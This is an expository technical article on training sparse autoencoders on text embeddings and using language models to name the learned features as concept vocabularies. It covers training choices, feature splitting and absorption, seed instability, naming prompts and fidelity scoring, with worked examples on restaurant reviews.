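# Naming sparse autoencoder features of text embeddings to build concept vocabularies

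## From a collection of texts to a list of named concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns a large dictionary of patterns and reconstructs each input from only a few of them. Since 2024, researchers have trained SAEs on text embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model computes to represent whole texts. Each learned pattern, called a feature, is active on a small share of the texts, and a language model can read some of those texts and write a short name for what they have in common. The names form a concept vocabulary, which analysts use to describe a collection or to form hypotheses about which concepts in a text are associated with an outcome outside it. The method suits people who have many texts and do not know beforehand which concepts matter. Its main weakness is that a name may misdescribe what the feature detects.

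In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) searched 200,000 Yelp restaurant reviews for properties that predict a review's rating, from one to five stars. The outcome to predict, here the rating, is called the target. Nobody can read that many reviews, and a person who read a thousand would still have to decide which of their many differences to count. A useful answer is a list of hypotheses, such as "reviews that mention food poisoning have lower ratings", that are specific enough to inform a restaurant owner and can be tested on new reviews.

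### Why nobody can read an embedding

An embedding model turns any text into a fixed-length list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. The model that Movva and colleagues used, text-embedding-3-small, returns 1,536 numbers per text. OpenAI's documentation page *Vector embeddings* gives an example that begins −0.0069, −0.0053, −0.00005, −0.0240. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists drawn as arrows, which is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. In a demonstration on 1,000 Amazon food reviews, OpenAI fitted a standard regression model to the embeddings and missed the true rating by 0.39 stars on average, so the embeddings evidently capture much of what separates a good review from a bad one. But the 1,536 numbers are unlabelled, so a prediction made from them doesn't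 explain the rating in terms of food or service.

Older representations did not have this trouble. In a bag of words, each position holds the frequency of one particular word, as *LDIR* (2025) notes in a comparison of readable embeddings. Position 417 of a text embedding need not measure any single property, such as rudeness, and a toy case shows why. Suppose embeddings had two numbers, with one review at (1, 0) and another at (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine similarity is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees moves the reviews to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.14, 0.99). Their similarity is still 0.6, so every search or grouping that relies on similarity gives the same result, but the second review's first number has changed from 0.6 to −0.14. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give the general argument for word embeddings, which is that one can scramble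 the axes, undo the scrambling in the next step of the computation, and have an identical model. Properties of the input may well correspond to directions in the space, but nothing makes those directions coincide with the axes.

(OpenAI's embeddings depart from this symmetry a little. The company trains them so that users can cut numbers off the end of the list and keep a working embedding. That makes early positions more important than late ones, without giving any single position a meaning.)

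Finding the right rotation would not be enough either, because a model may store more properties than it has dimensions. A space of 1,536 dimensions can hold only 1,536 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Using nearly perpendicular directions causes interference, meaning that the presence of one property looks like a faint presence of others. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition and showed it in small networks that had to represent five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were usually present, the network represented the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Rare properties seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere. These were tiny networks trained on synthetic data, and superposition in real text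 embeddings is a plausible explanation, not an established fact. The SAE is nevertheless based on this idea, and looks for many directions, only a few of which are used by any one text.

### Feature, concept and name

Much confusion about the method comes from treating features, concepts and names as the same thing. A feature is an entry in the learned dictionary, and its value on a given text is its activation. A concept is a property that a text has or lacks and that people can put into words. A name is the wording that a language model writes for a feature. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) call a feature interpretable when its activations correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Training encourages that correspondence but does not guarantee it.

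Sometimes a feature matches no single concept. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 12,288 features on embeddings of about 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences. One of its features is active on sentences about the football club Ajax, about a warship called Ajax and about the Greek hero. One could perhaps name it "contains the word Ajax", but that is a concept about spelling, and a language model shown only the football sentences would have no reason to propose it.

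A feature can also match a good concept but get a name that is too broad or too specific. Suppose a feature is active on complaints about high prices, and the language model names it "mentions price". That name is too broad, because it also fits reviews that praise a cheap lunch, on which the feature is inactive. Movva, Peng and colleagues warn in the documentation for their *HypotheSAEs* software that a language model may write a name that is too specific if it sees only the ten texts with the highest activations.

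In practice the analyst can measure only the mismatch between feature and name, because a concept is accessible only through some wording of it. The analyst has a language model judge whether the name fits each text, then compares these annotations with the feature's activations. The degree of agreement is the name's fidelity. This measurement can be wrong because the analyst must choose a cut-off to compare graded activations with yes-or-no annotations, and because the model can misjudge a text.

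### The pipeline in outline

For the restaurant reviews, the five steps in the software of Movva and colleagues run as follows.

1. An embedding model computes a list of numbers for every review.
2. An SAE learns a dictionary from these embeddings. The star ratings play no part. For a collection of about 100,000 texts the documentation suggests 1,024 features, of which eight may be active on any one text.
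3. A statistical procedure selects the features, often 20, whose activations best predict the ratings.
4. A language model reads about ten reviews on which a selected feature is active and ten on which it is not, and writes a name for what sets the first group apart.
5. A language model annotates held-out reviews, which the earlier steps never touched, for whether they contain each named concept. The analyst then checks whether reviews with the concept have higher or lower ratings.

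The method doesn't use the target until the third step, so the dictionary covers what the reviews are about in general, not just what predicts ratings. Selecting features before naming them also saves money, since a language model has to interpret 20 features instead of 1,024. On 20,000 Yelp reviews, the steps through scoring the names take about two minutes and cost roughly $0.40. Testing 20 names on 2,000 held-out reviews takes 40,000 annotations and costs about $3.50.

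In the last step, the annotating model sees only the feature's name and the review, not the feature's activation, so the held-out test evaluates the name rather than the feature. A feature may predict ratings well, but if its name describes something else, readers will draw a hypothesis about what the name describes instead of what the feature detects.

### What a concept vocabulary is for

A list of named concepts can serve as a set of hypotheses, as above, or replace the embedding itself. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) represents each text by its answers to yes-or-no questions that a language model wrote after comparing clusters of texts. The coarsest set has 213 questions and the finest has 13,914. To see why two texts count as similar, a person has to read every question that gets a yes for both, so a vocabulary can be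 too long to read even if each entry is readable.

The strictest use is the concept bottleneck model, a classifier that must predict through named concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write its prediction as f(g(x)), where g turns the input x into values for k concepts and f computes the target from those values alone. In their medical example, the model predicts the severity of arthritis from a knee x-ray through ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs. A radiologist who recognises a supposed bone spur as an artefact of the image can overwrite that value and get a corrected prediction. The change in the prediction shows how the model uses bone spurs, but doesn't establish how they affect knees.

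Predicting only from concepts need not reduce accuracy much. On the x-rays, Koh and colleagues found slightly smaller errors with this approach than with an ordinary network. On bird photographs, with 112 concepts and 200 species, their best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of the pictures, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. However, the concept values may leak other information about the input, and the second part of the model may rely on that information instead of on the concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains that this undermines both the interpretation and the corrections. Graded SAE activations would allow plenty of this leakage, more than yes-or-no annotations made from the name alone.

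*Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) uses concepts with more than two values. For example, "Food" in a restaurant review can be positive, negative or unknown. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes another design, in which GPT-4 labels the concepts and a linear model predicts from the labels. The work that used this design was limited to samples of 250 texts because it had to query GPT-4 repeatedly for every text.

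All these classifiers need a list of concepts, and analysts had three main sources before SAEs. Word counts show which words and phrases correlate with the target, but counting a phrase such as "oil companies" in speeches does not distinguish praise from attacks. Topic models sort a collection into themes and return lists of words or documents, which a person must interpret. Experts or language models can propose concepts in plain language, but experts propose what they already suspect, and a language model can process only a few example texts at a time.

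### A short history

Before SAEs were used on text embeddings, researchers had trained them on images and, from 2023, on the internal layers of language models, where single neurons also tend to respond to several unrelated things. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied them to embeddings of whole texts, with one set of SAEs for the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and another for those of 153,000 computer science papers. One language model, the Interpreter, named each feature, and another, the Predictor, tried to guess from the name which unseen abstracts would activate it. O'Neill and colleagues wanted to steer literature searches by turning features up or down, and they worked without a target variable.

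Around the same time, *Discover-then-Name* (2024) took a similar approach to images. It trained an SAE on the representations of CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in a shared space, named each feature with a word from a large vocabulary, and built a concept bottleneck model on the named features.

Movva, Peng and colleagues added the target in 2025 and called the method HypotheSAEs. They reported that it produced more statistically significant hypotheses than three competing methods on reviews, headlines and congressional speeches. Others soon used SAE features for related tasks. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), written for economists, applies formal statistical tests to large sets of concepts. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compare whole datasets and trace changes in the behaviour of OpenAI's models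 over time. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the selection step so that researchers can account for other variables when choosing predictive features.

### Measuring agreement and prediction

Nearly all of this work uses the same few measures, and one invented table is enough to define them. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 reviews, a feature, and the name "complains about rude staff".

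| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name fits the review | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Name does not fit | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of reviews fitting the name that also activate the feature, 40/60 = 0.67. Recall is the share of reviews activating the feature that also fit the name, 40/50 = 0.80. A name that is too broad lowers precision, and one that is too narrow lowers recall. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.73, and is high only if both precision and recall are high. Plain accuracy, the share of all reviews on which the name and feature agree, would be a poor substitute because it is 97% here but would still be 95% for a name that fitted no reviews.

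F1 depends on the mix of active and inactive texts. If the analyst scores the same name for the same feature on 100 active and 100 inactive reviews, chosen at random within each group, about 80 of the active and 2 of the inactive ones will fit the name. Precision rises to 0.97 and F1 to 0.88. An F1 score from a balanced sample is therefore a poor guide to how many texts in the full collection the name would wrongly include.

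Predicting a target requires other measures. One is the separation score, which is the target's average among texts with the concept minus its average among texts without it. If the counts stay the same but the columns now stand for "one-star review" and "any other rating", 67% of reviews with the concept have one star, compared with 1% of those without it, so the separation score is about 0.66.

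AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to yes-or-no targets. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For a single yes-or-no concept, AUC is the average of the share of positive cases that have the concept (40/50) and the share of negative cases that lack it (930/950), which is 0.89 here.

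R-squared is the share of the target's variance that a prediction accounts for, and it also suits numerical targets such as star ratings. For one yes-or-no concept and a least-squares fit,

R² = p(1 − p) × S² / Var(Y),

where p is the share of texts with the concept, S the separation score and Var(Y) the variance of the target. The table gives 0.06 × 0.94 × 0.656² / (0.05 × 0.95) = 0.51.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), two concepts with similar separation scores can have very different R-squared values. In the Yelp results of Movva and colleagues, mentions of food poisoning have a separation score of −2.32 stars and criticism of service or staff has −2.25, but their R-squared values are 0.02 and 0.61. By the formula, p(1 − p) must be roughly thirty times as large for criticism of service or staff as for food poisoning. Reviews that mention food poisoning have similarly low ratings, but there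 are so few of them that the concept explains hardly any of the variation in ratings.

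## Training the sparse dictionary and setting how fine its features are

An SAE's encoder turns an embedding into activations, one per feature and nearly all zero, and its decoder rebuilds the embedding from the few nonzero ones. Training adjusts both parts until the rebuilt embeddings are close to the originals, without using any predefined concepts. The assumption is that if only a few features can describe each text, the features that give the smallest reconstruction errors will correspond to properties that many texts share.

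### The top-k autoencoder

Let e be a text's embedding, a list of D numbers, and let M be the number of features in the dictionary. Movva and colleagues compute the activations z and the reconstruction ê as follows.

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(e − b_pre) + b_enc))

ê = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder first subtracts b_pre, which starts at the centre of the collection, leaving what distinguishes this text from a typical one. It then multiplies the result by W_enc, which has one row per feature, and adds the constants b_enc. This gives each feature a score, which is a weighted sum of the centred embedding's numbers plus a constant. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative scores to zero. In the decoder, each column of W_dec is one feature's direction in embedding space. The reconstruction is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied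 by the feature's activation, plus the constants b_dec.

If a dictionary has five features, k = 2, and a text's scores before TopK (its pre-activations) are (0.9, 0.1, −0.2, 0.6, 0.3), TopK keeps the two largest scores and sets the rest to zero, so z = (0.9, 0, 0, 0.6, 0). The fifth feature had a positive score but ends up at zero because two others scored higher. An activation of zero therefore does not mean that the text lacks the property that feature represents.

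The training loss on one text is the squared distance between embedding and reconstruction, L = ‖e − ê‖². Suppose the embedding is (1.0, 0.5), the first and fourth features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and b_dec is zero. The reconstruction is then (0.9, 0.6) and the loss is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Training computes this loss over batches of texts and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to lower it. It also keeps every direction at length one, so a larger activation always means a larger contribution. With 1,024 features and embeddings of 1,536 numbers, the two matrices hold about 3.1 million weights, few enough to train on a laptop.

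Earlier SAEs used an L1 penalty, which is a penalty on the sum of the activations, instead of a fixed k. This pushes most activations to zero, but O'Neill and colleagues avoided it because it also pushes the remaining ones below their true values.

TopK brings a problem of its own. A feature outside the top k contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the loss gives no signal for improving it. A feature that never reaches the top k is "dead" and stays that way. The usual cure is an auxiliary loss,

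L_aux = ‖W_dec z_aux − (e − ê)‖²,

where z_aux holds the activations of a few dead features and e − ê is what the active features failed to reconstruct. In the toy example that remainder is (0.1, −0.1), and training would turn dead features towards it. Movva and colleagues use up to 2k dead features at a time and minimise L + L_aux/32. They treat a feature as dead after 256 consecutive training steps without selection, which at 512 texts per step is about 131,000 texts. The cure seems to work on text embeddings. O'Neill and colleagues had no dead features left at the end of training, and Shin and Kim had between 0.5% and 1% in dictionaries of 4,096 to 12,288 features.

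### What M and k control

Movva and colleagues explain granularity with an imagined series of SAEs for restaurant reviews. With M = 16 and k = 4, one feature might activate whenever a review mentions price. Doubling M to 32 might give separate features for high prices and low prices. Also doubling k to 8 might add features for more marginal properties, such as the number of exclamation marks.

They conclude that raising either M or k makes features more granular. Since each text has at most k active features out of M, the average feature is active on at most k/M of the texts. Raising M lowers that fraction, so features become narrower. Raising k increases the fraction, but it also leaves room for a text's less prominent properties, which would otherwise be left out in favor of its main topics.

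The values that Movva and colleagues chose for their experiments span a wide range.

| Collection | Training texts | (M, k) | k/M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles, target built from 5 topics | about 8,000 | (32, 4) | 12.5% |
| Wikipedia articles, target built from 15 topics | about 8,000 | (64, 4) | 6.3% |
| Congressional bills | about 17,000 | (64, 4) | 6.3% |
| News headlines | about 14,000 | (256, 8) and (32, 4) | 3.1% and 12.5% |
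| Yelp reviews | 200,000 | (1024, 32) | 3.1% |
| Excerpts of congressional speeches | 114,000 | (4096, 32) | 0.8% |

For every candidate pair (M, k), they trained an SAE and fitted a regression limited to a fixed number of features, then kept the pair that best predicted the target on validation texts. So the target helped decide which SAE they used, although it plays no part in training one. For example, the two Wikipedia rows use the same articles with different targets, and the dictionary chosen for one is twice as large as the dictionary chosen for the other.

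In their current documentation, Movva and colleagues replace the search with rules of thumb for (M, k): (64, 4) for about 1,000 texts, (256, 8) for about 10,000 and (1024, 8) for about 100,000. The average feature is then active on at most 62, 312 and 781 texts respectively, which leaves plenty of examples for naming it. The recommended k for large collections is a quarter of the value used in the Yelp and Congress experiments. Movva and colleagues advise choosing M based on the number of texts and k based on the length and complexity of each text.

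A small collection limits how large a useful dictionary can be. On the headlines, predictions from all the SAE's activations had an AUC 0.08 lower than predictions from the original embeddings. Enlarging the dictionary did not recover the loss, and Movva and colleagues suspect that 14,000 headlines are too few to train more features. On the speeches, which included eight times as many texts, all the activations together predicted party about as well as the embeddings did.

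### Reconstruction error does not say when to stop

A year earlier, O'Neill and colleagues had trained much larger SAEs, with 3,072 to 12,288 features and k from 16 to 128. They used the same OpenAI embedding model on their astrophysics and computer science abstracts. They measured reconstruction error relative to the error from always predicting the average embedding, so 1 means the SAE does no better than that average and 0 means perfect reconstruction.

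For a fixed number of active features k, the error followed a power law in dictionary size M, error = c × M^(−α), with α between 0.12 and 0.18. Doubling the dictionary lowers the error by only 8% to 12%. Increasing k has a much larger effect. On the astrophysics abstracts with k = 16, quadrupling the dictionary from 3,072 to 12,288 features reduced the error from 0.226 to 0.196, while keeping 3,072 features and raising k to 128 reduced it to 0.111. Error also followed a power law in training compute, falling by roughly 7% to 10% with each doubling.

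These curves are smooth and have no bend that shows when a dictionary is big enough. An analyst who judged SAEs by reconstruction alone would keep increasing M and k, but O'Neill and colleagues found that names matched features less well as both grew. Movva and colleagues instead chose by prediction on validation texts, which ties the choice to the purpose of the analysis but doesn't determine how much detail a reader wants. For the Wikipedia articles on battles since 1800, their method proposed "is about a historical battle", a valid concept but too broad for the topic it had to recover.

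### Splitting, absorption and families

When a larger dictionary has several narrow features where a smaller one had a single broad feature, researchers call it feature splitting. O'Neill and colleagues traced it by taking each feature in a larger SAE and finding the feature in a smaller SAE with the most similar direction. All three of their main astrophysics SAEs have a general feature for periodicity. Only the largest also has one for quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars, a kind of bright galactic nucleus. (The three SAEs differ in k as well as in M, so one cannot attribute the finer features to dictionary size alone.)

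Some new features in a larger SAE only appear to come from splitting. The largest SAE had new features for Lemaître–Tolman–Bondi models of the universe and for Lyman break galaxies, and the closest feature to both in the smaller SAEs was "Luminous Blue Variables", a type of star. The three subjects have little in common beyond their abbreviations, LTB, LBG and LBV. Other features do not split, such as the one for O-type stars, which appears in all three SAEs with nearly the same direction, at a cosine similarity above 0.98.

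Splitting can be useful, since "mentions low prices" is a sharper hypothesis than "mentions price". It can also fill a vocabulary with near-duplicates. The 15 statistically significant Yelp hypotheses of Movva and colleagues include "mentions rude or aggressive behavior from restaurant staff", "criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff" and "complains about rude or unprofessional behavior from staff or management".

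Feature absorption is harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, summarise an example that Chanin and colleagues found in the internal layers of language models. When an SAE has a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for the word "lion", the general feature can be inactive on "lion". Sparsity encourages this because, if the direction for "lion" already includes a component for the initial letter, one active feature can represent both the word and its first letter, leaving a place in the top k for another feature.

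With absorption, a general price feature in restaurant reviews would activate on reviews that mention price, except those that mention cheap cocktails at happy hour, which a narrower feature covers. Even a sensible name such as "mentions price" would then be too broad, and the error would come from the dictionary, not the naming.

In a feature family, by contrast, the general feature stays active alongside the specific ones. To find families, O'Neill and colleagues counted how often two features were active on the same abstract and divided by how often one of the two was active overall. They used this ratio as the strength of the link between the features. They dropped weak links, kept the strongest ones that form a tree, and pointed each link from the more frequent feature to the rarer one. A family is a parent feature and all the features below it in the tree. One family in the astrophysics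 SAE concerns machine learning and includes features for Gaussian processes, regression analysis and generative adversarial networks.

In a true hierarchy, child features should occur with their parent much more often than with one another. In the median family, they did so 11 times as often for astrophysics with k = 16, but only 1.2 times as often for computer science with k = 64, so the typical computer science family was barely hierarchical. Depending on the SAE, 23% to 41% of features belonged to a family with a clear meaning. The method cannot find a parent whose children have absorbed it, because it relies on parent and child being active together.

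### Getting several levels of detail at once

The simplest remedy is to train two SAEs of different sizes and concatenate their activations. Movva and colleagues did this for the headlines, combining 256 fine features with 32 coarse ones, which improved prediction on validation data. The selection step can then use a general feature, a specific one, or both. But the combined dictionary is likely to contain the same concept twice, and each SAE may still have gaps from absorption.

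Matryoshka training nests the levels inside a single SAE. In Movva and colleagues' example, the dictionary has 1,024 features, and training averages three reconstruction losses, which use the first 64 features, the first 256, and all 1,024. The first 64 must produce a decent reconstruction on their own, so they need to cover broad properties, and splitting them into narrow ones would raise the first loss. The later features can add detail. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, cite this kind of training as a response to absorption. Movva and colleagues offer Matryoshka training as an option but have not tested it thoroughly for generating hypotheses, and their published results come from ordinary top-k SAEs.

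Top-k gives a three-word review as many active features as a long one, whereas batch top-k lets the number vary. During training, it keeps the k × B largest activations across a batch of B texts. Suppose k = 2 and a batch holds two reviews with activations (0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0). The four largest are 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, so the first review keeps three features and the second keeps one. After training, a learned threshold replaces the ranking, so a text's activations do not depend on the other texts in its batch. According to Movva and colleagues, the resulting features can be richer and less redundant.

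### One embedding per document, or features from every token

So far, each text has had a single embedding. Jiang and colleagues instead use the internal activations of a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, as it processes a document. They call this model the reader. At each token (a word or piece of a word), an SAE that others had already trained on the reader computes 65,536 activations, one per feature. Jiang and colleagues keep each feature's largest activation in the document. If a feature's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 2.1 and 0.3, its value for the document is 2.1.

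Pooled features keep details that a summary of the whole text might lose. When Jiang and colleagues searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a document about repetitive loops, while pooled features returned one that contained a loop, repeating "de la peur et". In another test, on 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems, ordinary embeddings grouped the solutions by subject, such as money or time, while using only the pooled features about reasoning grouped them by how the writer explained the steps.

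Those comparisons were with plain embeddings, though, not with SAEs trained on them. An SAE cannot recover what the embedding has lost, but embeddings retain some style. Features of document embeddings have captured enthusiastic exclamation marks in the Yelp reviews and humorous writing in scientific abstracts.

A document-level SAE is usually trained on the collection under study, which should have at least about 1,000 texts and preferably many more. All its features then concern that subject, so a few hundred or a few thousand may be enough. The pooled approach needs no training on the new collection, because the SAE has already learned its features from a dataset of a million chatbot conversations. It can therefore pick out very rare patterns. Jiang and colleagues added ten artificial texts with unusual combinations of properties, such as Croatian with many emojis, to 990 others and recovered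 the combinations. A document-level SAE with 64 features would probably have no feature for a pattern found in only ten texts.

The pooled features worked better on chat data and other material close to the SAE's training data than on other texts, so they might work poorly on an archive of medieval charters. Running every document through a model with 70 billion parameters also takes much more compute than embedding it. Taking the maximum can cause problems for prediction because a longer document has more tokens on which a feature might be active, so features may correlate with a target only because document length does.

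Embeddings of long documents are also a problem, because an SAE with k = 8 can describe a ten-page report by at most eight features. Movva and colleagues recommend splitting documents of more than about 500 words into pieces of 250 to 500 words and giving each piece the target value of the whole document. Some pieces will then have a target value that has little to do with their content.

### A fact about the texts or an accident of training

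Training starts from random weights, so different random seeds give different dictionaries. If the differences are large, whether a concept appears in the vocabulary may depend partly on the seed.

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the internal activations of language models with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Two with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Even across nine of the Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

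Many of the features that the runs did not share were still meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. A single run therefore misses some good features that another run would have found.

A larger experiment found less instability. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between. The percentages are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who used different models and also required the encoder directions to agree. Removing some of the stable features damaged the reconstruction much more than removing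 four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features were active less often and more likely to concern surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words.

As a group, the unstable features still occupied much the same region of the space in every run, even though their individual directions changed, so they were not pure noise. For example, one run might find three directions along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and a second run might find a rotated set that includes a direction midway between all three axes. That direction has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with each axis, so a threshold of 0.7 would count it as new, even though both sets describe the same space.

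Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that there may be no single correct set of features because some concepts are continuous. In a language model's activations, the days of the week form a loop, and temperatures lie along a curve. An SAE can cover a curve with several features, each active on one stretch, and many ways of dividing the curve are equally good. Satisfaction with a meal is plausibly continuous too, so one run might separate mediocre meals from bad ones at a different point than another. The number of active features, k, also matters. In an artificial test with known curves, a compact group of features captured them best at around k = 4.

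A readable name is weak evidence that training found anything. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze parts of SAEs at or near their random starting values, trained only the rest, and found that several of these SAEs had interpretability scores comparable to those of fully trained ones. When the encoder was random, so that training had no influence on which inputs activated a feature, roughly 30% of features still scored above 0.7. For text embeddings, Movva and colleagues found that names fitted SAE features much better than the embedding's raw axes, but raw axes are a different baseline from an SAE with a random encoder.

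All of these stability experiments used the internal activations of language models, so it is unclear whether features learned from text embeddings would be more or less stable. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between runs rises as dictionaries get smaller and as k falls, which favours the small dictionaries and low k used for text embeddings. But overlap also rises with longer training, and a collection of 10,000 reviews is very little data compared with the eight billion tokens in their main experiment. They also found that SAEs with an L1 penalty agree more across seeds than top-k SAEs, so top-k, the standard choice for text embeddings, gives up some stability.

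Small SAEs take little enough compute that an analyst can train one several times, check which features recur, and treat the others with more caution. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of many runs, removed duplicates, and built a new SAE from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE.

Instability does not invalidate a hypothesis that passes a test on held-out texts, because the test uses the feature's name and does not depend on whether another seed would have produced the feature. Instability matters more when a feature is missing. If a single run produces no feature for food poisoning, that is poor evidence that the reviews never mention it or that mentioning it is unrelated to the rating.

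## How a language model names a feature

To name a feature, a language model is given about twenty texts, half of which activate the feature strongly, and describes what sets that half apart. The prompt does not include the feature's direction in embedding space and often omits the activations too, so the name depends heavily on which texts the analyst's program picks.

### From activations to a name

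In their published experiments, Movva and colleagues name a feature in five steps.

1. Rank all texts on which the feature has a positive activation, from highest to lowest.
2. Draw ten texts at random from the top tenth of the ranking and ten from the bottom tenth, and cut any longer than 256 words.
3. Show both groups to GPT-4o and ask for one property that is present in the first group and absent from the second.
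4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random draws until there are three candidate names.
5. Have a cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, judge whether each candidate fits 100 strongly active and 100 weakly active texts. Compute each candidate's F1 and keep the best.

The candidates differ because each is based on different texts and the model runs at a temperature of 0.7, which adds some randomness to its wording. When Movva and colleagues generated ten candidates for each of 20 Yelp features, the median F1 across features was 0.79 for the best candidate and 0.53 for the worst. For one feature, the best candidate was "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds". The worst was that the restaurant or its management was trying to respond to a complaint, which is true of many reviews about refunds but also of many others.

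The language model names a feature from a small sample of texts. In the Yelp dictionary, the average feature can be active on as many as 6,250 of the 200,000 reviews, but its three candidate names are based on at most 60 of them. Scoring the names uses more texts. At 200 annotations per name, scoring three names for each of 20 features takes 12,000 annotations.

### What the prompt asks for

The prompt gives the language model the role of a researcher who has trained a neural network and wants to know which properties of a text make one neuron fire. Sample answers in the prompt, such as "contains multiple single-digit numbers", show that the property can concern form or style as well as topic. The property should be concrete and objective, and it must be specific enough to exclude the contrast texts.

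The most important rule is that the name should be as specific as possible while still applying to every text in the first group. Movva and colleagues illustrate this with texts that all mention Golden or Labrador retrievers. The right name is "mentions retriever dogs", because "mentions dogs" is broader than necessary and "mentions Golden retrievers" leaves out the Labradors.

Under this rule, a single text can change the correct answer. If all ten sampled texts happen to mention golden retrievers, the model should answer "mentions golden retrievers", even if the feature is just as active on texts about Labradors elsewhere in the collection. If one of the ten mentioned a poodle instead, the correct name would be "mentions dogs".

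The model must also give exactly one description, which suits a feature with one meaning. *NeuronScope* (2026), which presents a method for naming individual neurons in language models, argues that a single description of a neuron with several unrelated meanings tends to be a vague generalisation. The feature for the football club, the warship and the hero called Ajax would have the same problem.

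Analysts can add instructions for their own subject. In the example provided with their software, Movva and colleagues tell the model that all the texts are Yelp restaurant reviews and that names should describe a specific aspect of the review, such as long waits for service. Such instructions should make the names more relevant, but they also convey what kind of concept the analyst expects, while the method is attractive mainly because it can find concepts that nobody expected.

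### Why the strongest texts give narrow names

The texts that activate a feature most strongly often share something narrower than the feature's full range. When Movva and colleagues sampled from the top tenth on the Wikipedia articles, the resulting names were too specific. They give the example of "articles about Napoleon" for a feature that is active on articles about European leaders in general.

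For example, suppose 90% of the articles in the top tenth are about Napoleon and the rest are about other leaders. Ten random articles from this group will all be about Napoleon with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, and the specificity rule then produces the narrow name. If the analyst samples from the top fifth instead, and 70% of those articles are about Napoleon, the probability drops to 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03.

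Scoring the candidates may not correct the error, because the positive texts for scoring come from the same part of the ranking. Suppose the positives are 100 strongly active articles, 90 about Napoleon and ten about other European leaders. The negatives are 100 weakly active articles, 40 of which are also about other European leaders. "About Napoleon" then has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.95. "About a European leader" has a recall of 1, but its precision is 100/140 = 0.71 and its F1 is only 0.83, so the procedure keeps the narrow name.

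Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) tested sampling directly in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They studied more than 500 features of SAEs trained on a language model's internal activations, where a feature is active on particular tokens. Llama 3.1 70B named each feature from short passages drawn either from the top of the activation range or from all of it. They then checked each name on 100 active passages, spread evenly over the range, and 100 inactive ones. Names based on the top passages excluded inactive passages better but missed more of the weakly active ones, and were less accurate on average.

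Two of their features show that either kind of sampling can produce the worse name. Given the top passages, the model described one feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Given passages from the full range, it added "buff" and the television character Buffy, and accuracy at telling active from inactive passages rose from 74% to 93%. For the other feature, the full range led to a vague name about words near prepositions and articles, with 54% accuracy, barely better than guessing. The top passages led to a clear name about food and leftovers, with 89% accuracy.

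These accuracies depend on treating weakly active passages as examples of the concept, whereas Movva and colleagues treat weakly active texts as negatives. If the passages about Buffy were weakly active, their scoring would penalise the name that includes her. The two groups could therefore prefer different names for the same feature because they disagree about whether a weak activation means that the concept is present.

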